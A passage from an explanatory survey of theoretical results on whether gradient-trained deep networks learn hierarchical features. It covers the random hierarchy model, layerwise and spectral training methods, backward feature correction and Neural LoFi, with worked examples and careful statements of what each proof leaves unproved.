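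The staged method is predicted to need about d^(k+ε) examples. For k = 2, ε = ½ and d = 100, that is 100,000, compared with 100 million for a kernel method, which treats the same target as a general polynomial of degree 4. This comparison assumes that g leaves its input unchanged. If g is a polynomial of degree p, the kernel method needs about d^(4p) examples, while the number the staged method needs stays the same.

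Tabanelli and colleagues now claim to have proved less of this separation than they did in February. In their summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, they wrote that they had proved the staged strategy can need far fewer examples. A later revision of the paper proves that, for ε below ⅓, the matrix contains the right signal along the true feature directions. It now only conjectures that the matrix's leading eigenvectors recover those directions, and its theorem about the next level assumes the true features as input. The separation therefore depends on an unproved step. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error does fall near the predicted d^2.5, but these use ε = ½, which is outside the range of the theorems.

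The link with ordinary training is also unproved. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a related spectral procedure as an approximation to gradient training from very small starting weights.

### Why the theorems do not yet describe edges, parts and objects

All four main results simplify the data, the target and the training in similar ways.

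| Work | Inputs | Planted structure | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and colleagues | Independent random signs | A few relevant inputs | Gradient descent with fresh examples at each step |
| Wang and colleagues | Independent Gaussians | One polynomial feature | Two stages, with a random first layer |
| Dandi and colleagues | Independent Gaussians | Hidden sums combined into one feature | One layer at a time |
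| Tabanelli and colleagues | Independent Gaussians | Polynomial features combined into one | Spectral calculations, one level at a time |

Of the assumptions in these theorems, independent Gaussian inputs are the least like photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, except at edges. Gaussian inputs lack this structure, and only the labels distinguish one direction in them from another, so any feature the network learns must come from the target. Yet, as Yosinski and colleagues pointed out, edge filters appear even when training uses no labels. This suggests that early features depend heavily on the structure of the images, which the theorems assume away.

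The planted features also differ in form from those that visualisation finds. The polynomial p has to depend on many inputs so that its distribution is nearly Gaussian, which makes it recoverable, whereas an edge detector or a snout detector depends on a small patch. The deeper targets of Dandi and colleagues are trees in which each intermediate feature contributes to only one feature above it, but InceptionV1 uses the same edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings. None of the networks in these proofs is convolutional.

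Nobody knows whether the label "Samoyed" is a function of the required kind either. The conditions on g and P ensure that the labels reveal the lower features early. Labels on photographs may do this too, but a theorem about Gaussian inputs can't show that they do.

Training in stages may be the least serious of these simplifications, since joint training worked about as well in the experiments of Wang and colleagues and Dandi and colleagues. The limited depth is a more serious problem, because the complete proofs for gradient descent cover only one nonlinear feature between the input and the label. To learn a hierarchy of edges, parts and objects, several successive layers must each learn from features that the layer before has learned only approximately.

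## Has hierarchical learning been proved for deeper networks?

Gradient training can provably learn some artificial hierarchies with many levels. Each proof relies on the lower layers learning something useful while the upper layers are still untrained. In one, the final labels carry statistical information about the lower levels. In another, every example also comes with labels for those levels. In the oldest, from 2020, the lower layers start out slightly wrong and improve once the upper layers train alongside them.

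### A hierarchy made of rewriting rules

The random hierarchy model is an artificial classification task whose hierarchy is fully known. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* to measure how much data deep networks need. To generate each example, a program replaces a label with a string of s symbols, then replaces each of those symbols with s more, and so on through L levels. Every symbol has m replacement rules, and the program picks one of them at random each time. The researchers draw the rules themselves at random once, then keep them fixed. The network receives only the final string and has to predict the label.

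Take s = 2, L = 3 and m = 4, with 8 possible labels and a vocabulary of 8 symbols at each level below them. One example might develop like this:

| Stage | String |
|---|---|
| Label | dog |
| After one round | B F |
| After two rounds | c a h c |
| Input to the network | 2 7 5 5 1 4 6 3 |

The symbol c appears twice, and the program rewrote it as 2 7 the first time and as 6 3 the second. These pairs are synonyms, so swapping them gives another input labelled dog, 6 3 5 5 1 4 2 7. No pair can come from two different symbols, so the input always determines the label.

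The program makes seven choices for each example, so it can produce 4⁷ = 16,384 strings for each label and 131,072 across all eight. A learner that treats these strings as unrelated needs a large share of them as training examples. Discovering the synonyms requires finding only 96 rules, which the learner can then use to replace each pair with a single symbol, shortening the string from eight symbols to four, then two, then one.

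Ren and colleagues state the conjecture that a deep network needs on the order of m^L examples to learn this model, while a shallow one needs on the order of m^(s^L). In the example, these are 4³ = 64 and 4⁸ = 65,536, ignoring constants. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula for deep networks also multiplies by the number of labels, which gives 8 × 64 = 512.

### What the experiments measured

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers using stochastic gradient descent. They counted a task as learned when the error on new examples fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. Across many settings, the number of training examples needed closely followed the number of labels times m^L and didn't depend on the size of the vocabulary. Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results, so the network didn't need the shape of the tree built into it.

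The evidence about shallow networks is more limited. It comes from two-layer networks on hierarchies with L = 2 and s = 2, where each input has only four symbols. The number of examples these networks needed to reach an error just 30% below that of guessing grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. With 8 labels, 8 symbols and 8 rules per symbol, such a hierarchy has 4,096 possible inputs, while the formula for deep networks gives 512 examples. With a third level, there are about 17 million possible inputs, and the formula gives 4,096 examples. The very large advantage claimed for depth in larger hierarchies is therefore an extrapolation.

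Depth also wasn't enough without feature learning. In the lazy regime, where features barely change, deep networks needed an exponentially growing amount of data even when their architecture matched the tree.

To see what the successful networks had learned, the researchers swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed. With enough training data, the second layer stopped responding to swaps of input pairs, the third layer stopped responding to swaps one level up, and so on, so the layers had recovered the hierarchy in order. But invariance to every level appeared at the same training set size, which suggests that the networks could not learn the other levels until they had learned a particular one.

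### Why each level multiplies the data by m

Synonyms can be identified from the labels because they occur with each label in the same proportion. Suppose 30% of the strings starting with 2 7 are dogs and 10% are cats. The same percentages must hold for strings starting with 6 3, because both pairs stand for c and affect the label only through c. A pair that stands for another symbol will usually have different percentages.

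These differences shrink as the hierarchy gets deeper. For a given label, L choices determine the first pair of the input, so there are m^L routes from the label to that pair. With a vocabulary of v symbols, the routes lead to mv possible pairs, or m^L/(mv) routes per pair on average. If the routes are roughly independent, this number varies by about its square root, and the relative difference between pairs is about

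1/√(m^L/(mv))

In a training set of P examples with n labels, each combination of a pair and a label occurs about P/(nmv) times, so the relative sampling error is about

1/√(P/(nmv))

The two are equal when P = nm^L. In the example, there are 64/32 = 2 routes per pair, and each combination appears 512/256 = 2 times in 512 examples. A fourth level would multiply the number of routes by four and halve the relative difference, so the learner would need four times as many examples.

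Cagnetta and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing rules that made every pair equally common under every label. Deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Parity is a special case of this altered task, and gradient training fails on both for the same reason.

They also proved that a two-layer network that takes a single pair as input can learn to treat synonyms alike in one gradient step, given enough data. That proof covers the bottom of the hierarchy, and a proof for the levels above it came three years later.

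### Training one layer per level

Ren and colleagues proved in 2026 that a deep convolutional network can learn the whole hierarchy. Their network has one layer per level. Each layer divides its input into separate patches of s symbols and processes every patch the same way. It applies a fixed, random nonlinear transformation, then multiplies the result by a matrix of trainable weights and rescales the output so that its entries add to 1.

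Training starts with the layer nearest the input:

1. The bottom layer learns to predict the label from the first patch alone. The best it can do is to output the probability of each label given that patch, so synonyms produce almost the same list of probabilities.
2. The researchers freeze this layer and apply it to every patch. The string of eight symbols becomes a string of four lists, and the next layer learns to predict the label from the first two of them, using new examples.
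3. The process repeats until a single patch remains. That patch summarises the entire input, and the top layer's output is the network's answer.

In the example, 2 7 and 6 3 both turn into a list that begins with roughly 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". The network has no access to the symbol c, but it can use the list instead.

Training each layer is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, so gradient descent reliably finds the best solution. The difficulty is that every layer learns from slightly inaccurate lists, and these errors could build up. The random transformation prevents this. It approximates a measure of similarity between two lists h and h′:

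exp(−‖h − h′‖²/(2σ²))

With σ = 0.1, two lists that are 0.01 apart have a similarity of 0.995, while two that are 0.5 apart have a similarity of about 0.000004. The next layer therefore treats slightly different versions of a symbol as the same and different symbols as unrelated. Making a layer more accurate requires improving the layer below only by a factor that grows logarithmically, so errors don't explode in a deep network.

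The bottom layer needs the most data because it is furthest from the label. Ignoring other factors, the three layers in the example need 64, 16 and 4 training examples. This would explain why the networks of Cagnetta and colleagues learned every level at once, since enough data for the lowest level is more than enough for the others.

The total is m^((1+o(1))L), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as the problem grows. This term includes factors that can be substantial in small problems. In the example, the explicit bound multiplies 64 by at least v²m²sL = 6,144, giving at least 393,000 examples, three times the number of possible inputs. The theorem describes how the amount of data grows, but it doesn't give a practical estimate for a hierarchy this small.

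### What makes layerwise training work

Ren and colleagues argue that training one layer at a time can succeed on other hierarchies too, if three conditions hold.

The first is the one that parity fails: the output must correlate with the lower-level parts.

The signal must also be clean, meaning that a lower layer doesn't fit parts of the target that belong higher up. In the random hierarchy model, the signal is clean because of how the program generates the data. Once the program has chosen the symbol c, the choice between the pairs 2 7 and 6 3 is unrelated to the label, so the bottom layer has nothing misleading to fit.

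Finally, the lower-level features must be weakly identifiable, meaning that a layer that fits the labels well must also form features the next layer can use. These features needn't be the original symbols, but pairs with different meanings must have different lists of probabilities.

The theorem assumes that these differences are at least a certain size and that every possible patch is reasonably common. The researchers show that these assumptions usually hold for random rules when m, s and the vocabulary all grow like the logarithm of the input's length, but deliberately chosen rules could violate them.

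The designer also has to know the branching factor s, so that the network's patches line up with the tree. In the example, patches of three symbols would group 2 7 with the first symbol of the next pair. Ren and colleagues leave open the case where the tree is unknown. The fully connected networks in the earlier experiments did not have patches matched to the tree, so the need to know s may be a limit of the proof more than of training.

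In their June 2026 paper, they prove only the half of the conjecture about deep networks. Proving that depth is necessary would also require showing that no shallow network can learn the task from far fewer than m^(s^L) examples. The evidence for this second half is mainly the small experiments with two-layer networks and a heuristic argument.

### Targets closer to the bottom

Learning requires on the order of m^L training examples because the label is far from the lowest rules, so a target closer to those rules should require fewer. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) compared three targets on the random hierarchy model in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*. The last column extends the running example to ten levels, and the numbers ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

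| What the learner predicts | Order of the number of examples | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | m^L | 64 | 1,048,576 |
| Missing symbols of the input | vm^(L+1) | 2,048 | 33,554,432 |
| Its own higher-level symbols | vm³ | 512 | 512 |

In the last method, the learner first uses each pair to predict a symbol in a neighbouring part of the string. It groups pairs that give the same predictions, treats each group as a new symbol, and repeats the procedure on the shorter string. At every level, only three rules separate the pair from the symbol it predicts, so the learner needs almost no extra data for additional levels.

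Korchinski and colleagues proved this for a clustering algorithm. They also built a neural network that makes the same kind of predictions and trained all its levels together by gradient descent. In experiments, the data it needed grew as m to the power 2.9, close to the predicted 3, but they did not prove this for the network. The method uses no labels and finds every level except the labels, which would still require some labelled examples.

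### When every level has labels

Daniely goes further by supplying labels for the lower levels. Each example can have many labels, such as "curved line", "wheel" and "car". The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, and every other label is an easy function of simpler ones. The training data doesn't specify which labels are simple or how they depend on one another.

An "easy" function here is a polynomial threshold function, which gives its answer as the sign of a polynomial of low degree. Write true as +1 and false as −1. Then "a and b" is the sign of

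a + b − 1

which is positive only when both are true. "Exactly one of a and b" is the sign of −ab. Any function of at most K labels has a polynomial of degree K, so it qualifies if K is a small constant.

The network is residual. Half of each layer's weights are random and fixed, and the other half start at zero, so a layer adds nothing to its input until it is trained. Stochastic gradient descent trains the layers in order, each to predict all the labels.

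The first layer can learn only the simplest labels. Its predictions may have the right sign but be weak, such as 0.5 where the label is 1, and a polynomial that works for inputs of ±1 can fail on such values. The proof therefore uses several further layers to strengthen them. A suitable correction replaces a prediction x with

1.5x − 0.5x³

which turns 0.5 into 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Once the simple labels are close enough to ±1, the next layer can learn the labels that depend on them.

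The data and computation required are polynomial in the size of the problem, and the hierarchy can be very deep. According to Daniely, earlier results of this kind covered only targets that circuits of logarithmic depth could compute, whereas this class includes some that need polynomial depth. The network has to be even deeper than the hierarchy. With 10,000 training examples, the theorem requires more than 363 layers per level, even in the most favourable case.

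Extra labels make a big difference. If each example of the 30-bit parity problem also included the result of every XOR in the tree, the theorem would guarantee that this network could learn the whole tree. The same is true of a cryptographic function if every step of its calculation is labelled.

Daniely argues that human teachers provide such labels without meaning to, and illustrates this with a "brain dump" model. The model represents the teacher's brain as a circuit in which each neuron depends on a few neurons in the previous layer. The teacher can't list the neurons' states but can give labels, each the majority vote of a small random group of neurons. With enough labels, averaging those that involve a particular neuron reveals its state, so the labels form a hierarchy that the network can learn.

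The number of votes needed per layer of the brain grows faster than k²d log N, where k is the number of neurons in each vote, d the number in each layer and N the number of possible inputs. For votes of three neurons, 100 neurons per layer and 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, this expression is about 62,000. Real labels would also have to be as varied as random votes, which is hard to check.

A stronger assumption is that each training example has all its positive labels. Daniely acknowledges that examples usually have only one, such as "dog" without "animal". Other algorithms can learn these hierarchies from single labels, but it is an open problem whether gradient training of a network can.

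Ren and colleagues describe this supervision as giving the training algorithm the true intermediate results. They say the clean-signal condition then holds almost trivially, because nothing in training pushes a layer with its own labels to fit anything else. This is fair, although the network still has to learn which labels to build from which. The theorem shows that a deep network can assemble a hierarchy from labelled parts, but it doesn't explain how fur or ear detectors arise from the label "Samoyed" alone.

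### When the lower layers need repair

Some targets have only a final output and also lack a clean signal. Allen-Zhu and Li give this example:

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, a lower layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the next layer would use the result to compute the bracket. But a lower layer trained alone fits the best polynomial of degree 4, and it can reduce its error by approximating part of the bracket. It might learn (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴ instead. Every layer above then builds on a result that includes the unwanted x₃². If training then freezes the lower layer, no later step can remove this error.

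Further training of the lower layer can correct the error. Suppose the upper term has weight α = 0.1. The lower layer's features start with an error of about 0.1, because only the upper term distorts them. The upper layer builds on these features, so its version of the bracket is also wrong by about 0.1. The weight reduces the effect on the output to 0.01. The upper layer now accounts for most of the upper term, and only 0.01 is left to distort the lower layer. The next round reduces the error to 0.001, and so on. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

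A lower layer can also match the right values with the wrong features. The expressions (x₁² + 2x₂²)²/5 and (2x₁² − x₂²)²/5 add up to x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, but a later quadratic layer can't recover x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ separately from those two features. The proof avoids this with extra units that start from random weights. Together they learn many mixtures of x₁² and x₂², which the next layer can combine to produce the required features.

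The theorem covers networks whose units square their inputs, with connections that skip some layers. A variant of stochastic gradient descent learns the target to any desired accuracy, using data and time polynomial in the number of inputs, d. The algorithm starts training the layers one after another and keeps training the earlier ones as it adds later ones.

Each level of the target must contribute much less than the one below, so that the corrections stay small. The depth must also grow more slowly than log log d. With base-2 logarithms, log log d is about 4 for AlexNet's 155,000 input numbers and reaches 10 only when d = 2¹⁰²⁴. The result therefore covers deep networks only in a limited sense, although the depth has no fixed maximum.

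Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that kernel methods, and two-layer networks with polynomial units of the same total degree, need more than polynomial data or time on these targets. They give the reasons above for thinking that layerwise training fails, but don't prove it. They say they know of no other simple algorithm that succeeds.

### Freezing the layers of a real network

To look for backward feature correction in practice, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first nine convolutional layers of a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They then trained the rest of the network with some of those nine layers frozen.

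| Layers kept frozen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 69.8% |
| 1 to 7 | 72.3% |
| 1 to 5 | 76.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.6% |
| 1 only | 79.9% |
| None | 79.3% |

Freezing all nine layers lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Yet the layers changed little when the whole network trained together, and the average correlation between a unit's weights before and after this training was above 0.9. This fits the idea that lower features need only small corrections. It also fits Zeiler and Fergus's observation that the pictures of early layers settle within a few epochs, since a picture could look stable while the weights still change slightly.

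The experiment shows that lower layers trained alone are worse for the rest of the network, but not why. They may have picked up signals that belong in higher layers, which is the theory's explanation, or they may have discarded information that a small network didn't need but later layers did.

The visualisations address this more directly. In one, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the first layer of AlexNet alone for 80 epochs, then trained all five convolutional layers together for another 120. The first layer's filters showed some meaningful patterns after training alone and improved further when the other layers trained too. Allen-Zhu and Li also visualised deeper layers in networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their images. They interpret the pictures as showing that lower layers overfit to complex signals when trained alone, and that training the whole network removes this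 overfitting.

These comparisons are useful because they show the same units before and after the upper layers train. But the improvement was judged by eye, and other effects of longer training could also produce cleaner pictures. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence that lower layers benefit from training with upper ones. The overfitting explanation rests mainly on the theory.

### Deep algorithms without deep networks

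A proof that depth is necessary must rule out a whole class of shallow methods. *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (Mossel, 2016) did this for algorithms instead of networks, using a model of evolution. The objects to classify sit at the ends of a tree, and each has a string of letters like a DNA sequence. Whenever the tree branches, each letter in a new string is copied from the parent string with probability λ and otherwise drawn at random. Labels such as "mammal" apply to whole branches. The learner sees the strings of all the objects but the labels of only some.

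This differs from the random hierarchy model, where a separate tree generates each example. Here, one tree connects all the examples, and the task is to work out how they are related.

A "shallow" algorithm in this setting can use only summary statistics of the labelled data, such as how often each letter occurs in each position among mammals. Mossel proves that if every branch splits into b new ones and bλ² is less than 1, shallow algorithms do little better than guessing in a tall tree for some placements of the labels. Another efficient algorithm can rebuild the tree and label the remaining objects correctly if bλ is greater than 1, the alphabet is large enough and the strings aren't too short. With b = 4 and λ = 0.4, bλ² is 0.64 and bλ is 1.6, so only the algorithm that rebuilds the tree works for those placements.

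The results still hold in more elaborate versions of the model that rename the letters or let them interact. But "deep" here describes an algorithm that uses detailed relationships between the objects, and the proof does not involve a neural network. Ren and colleagues note that the work did not resolve the connection with gradient training.

### What unlimited data would reveal

In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, Kim, Sun and Liang (2026) ask whether a network's estimates of the features approach the true features as the amount of data grows. They define a layer's features as the eigenvectors of WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix. For a single unit with weights (3, 4), the only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along (0.6, 0.8), the same direction that activation maximisation finds.

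Their result covers targets composed of functions that each take few inputs. The numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden units in the network must all grow more slowly than the number of examples. The network may still have more weights than examples, since two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each have a million weights between them.

In their proof, Kim and colleagues add a little random noise to every layer, which turns the network into a chain of ordinary regressions. A special algorithm repeatedly fills in plausible values for the hidden units and refits each regression. They show that the noisy network and the one without noise have almost the same loss function with enough data, and conclude that the result also holds for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

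Two networks with the same loss function have the same best solution, but training usually doesn't reach it on parity. The result is therefore better evidence of what a well-fitted network would contain than of how quickly training could produce one.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Work | Data | Supervision | Algorithm | Depth | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mossel | Strings that change along an evolutionary tree | Labels for some objects | Tree reconstruction, no network | Tree of any height | Correct labels where shallow algorithms fail |
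| Allen-Zhu and Li | Gaussian and similar inputs | Final output only | Variant of SGD that keeps training earlier layers | Grows more slowly than log log d | Any accuracy with polynomial data and time |
| Daniely | Any inputs whose labels form a hierarchy | All labels of every example | Layerwise SGD | Any number of levels, with many layers for each | Small error with polynomial data and time |
| Ren and colleagues | Random hierarchy model | One label per example | Layerwise gradient descent | One layer per level | Correct labels from m^((1+o(1))L) examples |
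| Korchinski and colleagues | Random hierarchy model | None | Clustering, one level at a time | Any number of levels | All levels except the labels, from about vm³ examples |
| Kim and colleagues | Functions built from parts with few inputs | Final output only | Regression with filled-in hidden values | Can grow with the data | Features approach the true ones as the data grow |

Two results are most relevant to the claim that gradient training finds a hierarchy from final labels alone. Allen-Zhu and Li's result allows the layers to influence one another, as in ordinary training, but needs unusual units, a specialised algorithm and a depth that hardly grows. Ren and colleagues' result reaches greater depth with a much simpler procedure, but only because its data never require an upper layer to correct a lower one.

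Layerwise training also performs poorly on real images. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, moderately wide networks trained this way stopped improving after about three layers. The layerwise theorems prove that a hierarchy can be learned in stages, but they leave out something that matters in practice. Ren and colleagues suggest that future work could add backward feature correction to their layer-by-layer argument.

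## Can theory predict which features appear, and when?

To prove theorems about deeper networks, researchers plant a hierarchy in the data and study whether training recovers it. Nobody knows the hierarchy behind a collection of photographs in advance, so a theory of image networks would have to predict from the images and labels which features form, in what order, and from how many examples. In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), Dandi and colleagues attempt this with Neural LoFi, a method that replaces gradient training with a short calculation for each layer.

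### Filtering a layer with the labels

Suppose the task is to tell two kinds of image apart, with label y = +1 for one kind and −1 for the other. Let z be the list of activations in the current layer, which at the start is just the pixels. Neural LoFi then repeats four steps:

1. For every pair of activations, average y × zᵢ × zⱼ over the training images. The results form a matrix, C, of second moments weighted by the label.
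2. Find the eigenvectors of C and keep the few with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring their signs. Also keep the average of y × z, the direction that correlates with the label most directly.
3. Calculate each image's value along the directions kept. These values are the layer's learned features.
4. Pass the features through many units with random weights and a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The outputs are the activations for the next round.

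After the last round, a linear classifier makes the prediction.

In a simple example, each image patch has only two pixels, with values measured relative to grey. The label is +1 if the patch contains an edge and −1 if it is uniform.

| Patch | Label | Value along the edge direction (0.71, −0.71) | Value along the brightness direction (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | +1 | 2.8 | 0 |
| (−2, 2) | +1 | −2.8 | 0 |
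| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | −1.4 |

The two patches in each class cancel out, so the average of y × z is zero and no weighted sum of the pixels correlates with the label. But C is not zero. It has 1.5 on the diagonal and −2.5 off it, so its eigenvectors are the edge direction, with eigenvalue 4, and the brightness direction, with eigenvalue −1. Each eigenvalue is the average of the label times the squared feature, which for the edge direction is (8 + 8)/4 = 4.

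If Neural LoFi keeps one eigenvector, it keeps the edge filter. In the fourth step, random units with a positive weight respond to one edge patch and those with a negative weight to the other. The sum of their outputs is high for both edge patches and zero for the uniform ones, so a linear classifier can now separate the classes.

In general, the leading eigenvector gives the feature φ, a weighted sum of the current activations, for which the average of y × φ² is largest in absolute value. The weight vector must have length 1, which excludes features that need large weights, so the method favours features that are predictive and simple to compute from the previous layer. Neural LoFi builds a new measure of the similarity between images at each layer from the features it has just kept, whereas a kernel method uses one fixed measure.

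### How the matrix arises from gradient descent

Dandi and colleagues derive the matrix from layerwise gradient descent with very small starting weights. The weights in each layer, including the output layer, must also start much smaller than those in the layer before. This simplifies the gradient in three ways. The network's output is almost zero, so the error on each image is almost equal to its label. The untrained layers above multiply a unit's effect by a nearly constant factor. The unit's total input is so small that the slope of its nonlinear function is approximately linear in that input, c₀ + c₁(w·z), where w is the unit's list of weights.

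Each gradient step then changes w in proportion to

c₀ × average(y z) + c₁ × C w

The first term pushes every unit in the same direction, up to sign and size. The second stretches w along each eigenvector of C in proportion to its eigenvalue. In the two-pixel example, if each step adds 0.1 × Cw, it multiplies the edge component by 1.4 and the brightness component by 0.9. After ten steps, the factors are about 29 and 0.35. For some units the step has the opposite sign and the brightness component grows instead, so Neural LoFi ignores the signs of the eigenvalues. Each unit starts from different random weights and ends with a different mixture of the leading eigenvectors. The random map in the fourth step imitates this variety.

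The proof covers only a brief initial period. If the starting weights have size 0.01, the second term moves them by roughly 0.0001 in that time. The theorem therefore establishes a slight tilt towards the leading eigenvectors, whereas Neural LoFi keeps those eigenvectors and discards the rest. Dandi and colleagues hypothesise, more broadly, that this procedure is a useful stand-in for hierarchical learning. The theorem also requires a smooth nonlinear function, but most of their experiments use ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

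A second argument, which doesn't depend on the ordering of the weights, concerns the terms that the approximation leaves out, which involve products of more activations. If a layer has m effective degrees of freedom, there are about mᵏ independent patterns of degree k, so a random starting direction should have a squared overlap of only about 1/mᵏ with the relevant one. With m = 100, this is 0.01 for k = 1, 0.0001 for k = 2 and 0.000001 for k = 3. Dandi and colleagues had assumed that the overlap shrinks as the degree increases, and they found that it did when they measured it on photographs.

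Because of this approximation, Neural LoFi can't detect a feature that shows up only in products of three or more activations. It also never revises an earlier layer, so it leaves out backward feature correction.

### When a feature becomes learnable

Let ρ be the average of y × φ² over all possible images, ignoring its sign. A training set gives only an estimate of this average, and the method searches through many candidate features, some of which will correlate with the labels by chance. A real feature becomes learnable when ρ exceeds the largest chance correlation. For n training images, Dandi and colleagues bound the chance correlation by roughly

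r × √(D/n)

Here D is the effective dimension of the current activations, after removing the features already found. If the activations have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along independent directions, then

D = λ₁/(λ₁ + r) + λ₂/(λ₂ + r) + …

and r works out as the largest of these variances. A direction with variance r adds ½ to D, and one with a much smaller variance adds almost nothing. Setting ρ equal to the bound gives the number of images needed:

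n ≈ r²D/ρ²

Suppose ten directions have variance 1 and the rest have negligible variance, so D = 5. A feature with ρ = 0.1 then needs about 500 images, and one with ρ = 0.05 needs about 2,000. With 1,000 directions of variance 1, the feature with ρ = 0.1 would need about 50,000. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, and the formula assumes the method has already found the stronger features.

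The leading eigenvector of the measured matrix is mostly noise below the threshold and turns fairly abruptly towards the real feature above it. So features should appear one after another as the training set grows, even if overall accuracy improves smoothly.

A related calculation predicts the order in which features appear during training. For a two-layer network with d Gaussian inputs and a suitable target, gradient descent finds the hidden directions in order of their eigenvalues in the label-weighted matrix, largest first. The time to find each one is proportional to log(d)/λ, where λ is now its eigenvalue in that matrix, so a direction with a quarter of the eigenvalue takes about four times as long. Simon and colleagues describe a similar result from 2014, that deep networks with no nonlinear functions learn the strongest components of the relation between inputs and outputs first.

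### How one layer reveals the next feature

Suppose a patch has two pairs of pixels, and each pair contains an edge half of the time. The label is "yes" only if both pairs contain one. Let φ₁² be 1 if the first pair contains an edge and 0 if it doesn't, and define φ₂² the same way for the second pair. The label is then φ₁²φ₂², a fourth-degree function of the pixels, which a matrix of second moments can't fully capture.

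The label is "yes" for half of the patches with an edge in the first pair and for none of the others, so φ₁² correlates with it. The same is true of φ₂², so the first layer keeps both edge filters. After the random map, combinations of units can give the sizes of φ₁ and φ₂ without their signs. The label is the product of these sizes, which the second layer's matrix can detect. Discarding the other directions also lowers the effective dimension, which reduces the noise for later features.

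If the label is "yes" when exactly one pair contains an edge, the method fails for the same reason that gradient training struggles with parity. The first target has a property that this one lacks, which Dandi and colleagues call "low-degree compositionality". In a target with this property, each stage leaves a simple statistical trace in the representation that the previous stage provides.

### Animals and vehicles

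To test these ideas on photographs, Dandi and colleagues divided the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles. Neural LoFi had a lower error than both a linear classifier on the pixels and a network with random, unfiltered features. Keeping a moderate number of directions was often better than keeping all of them, and the best number stayed the same or grew as the training set grew. The theory predicts this, because more data should make weaker features distinguishable from noise.

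Neural LoFi matched or beat ordinary gradient descent when there were few training images or few training steps. Gradient descent did better with more of both. It was limited to a fixed number of steps, and its settings weren't tuned separately for each training set size, but Neural LoFi wasn't tuned much either.

In a convolutional version, C averages over all images and all positions within them. The leading first-layer filter responded to colour, and the next ones to local contrast and edges. Neural LoFi found these filters by calculating the eigenvectors of one matrix, without backpropagation. Simple correlations in labelled images are therefore enough to produce such filters. But this is weak evidence that the labels select them in ordinary networks, because edge filters also appear when training uses no labels, as Yosinski and colleagues noted.

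Dandi and colleagues displayed the sixth feature of each layer on several test images. It responded to edges and contrast almost anywhere in the early layers, but only to more structured patterns in later ones. However, this is only one feature, and they judged it by eye. When they trained a deeper network to classify photographs of celebrities by gender, the seventh feature also became more complex with depth, but the first stayed close to a brightness filter in every layer.

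To test the predicted sample sizes, Dandi and colleagues used all 60,000 images to calculate a reference version of each leading eigenvector and the number of images it should need. They then recalculated the eigenvectors on 100 random subsets of each size. In a fully connected network, the eigenvectors from the subsets began to match the reference ones near the predicted sizes and in roughly the predicted order. The researchers say that the predictions give the right scaling and order of magnitude but not exact numbers.

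For the convolutional network, the eight match scores were sorted from highest to lowest in every subset, and the predicted thresholds were sorted too, so their order was guaranteed to agree. Only the approximate sizes tested the theory. More importantly, both experiments tracked the eigenvectors of Neural LoFi itself. They show that the theory can estimate how much data its own procedure needs, but they don't test when the same features appear in a network trained by gradient descent. The prediction also requires a large reference dataset, so an engineer with 1,000 images could not use it to find out which features would appear with another 10,000.

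In a separate experiment, Dandi and colleagues compared Neural LoFi directly with gradient descent. They trained networks with four hidden layers and measured how much the eight strongest directions in each layer's weights overlapped with the space of features that Neural LoFi had kept for that layer. When they trained one layer at a time, the overlap rose in steps. Each layer moved towards its Neural LoFi features while it was training, and the layers already trained stayed roughly the same. When they trained all the layers together, the overlap no longer rose in clean steps.

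The layerwise result supports the derivation, which assumes layerwise training. The theory describes the order of events less well under joint training, which is the ordinary procedure. A high score on the measure is also fairly easy to reach, since the eight directions can lie anywhere in a space of 20 to 80 features. Such a score doesn't mean that the strongest features match one another.

### Reading features from gradients

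Another way to predict features uses ∇f(x), the gradient of the network's output f with respect to the pixels of an image x. Multiplying every pair of entries and averaging over images gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

AGOP = average(∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ)

The leading eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) are the directions in which changing the input affects the output most. For example, if f = (x₁ − x₂)²/2, the gradient is (x₁ − x₂) × (1, −1). The gradient is always a multiple of the edge filter (1, −1), so that filter is the AGOP's only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue.

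In 2024, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that after training, the matrix WᵀW for the first-layer weights W is approximately proportional to the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Simon and colleagues describe this "neural feature ansatz" as heuristic and inexact, but often strikingly accurate about the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW. Similar relations hold in deeper layers, and so far there are only partial explanations for them. Kim and colleagues call the eigenvectors of WᵀW a layer's features, so the relation links these features to the directions in the layer's input that most affect the trained network's output.

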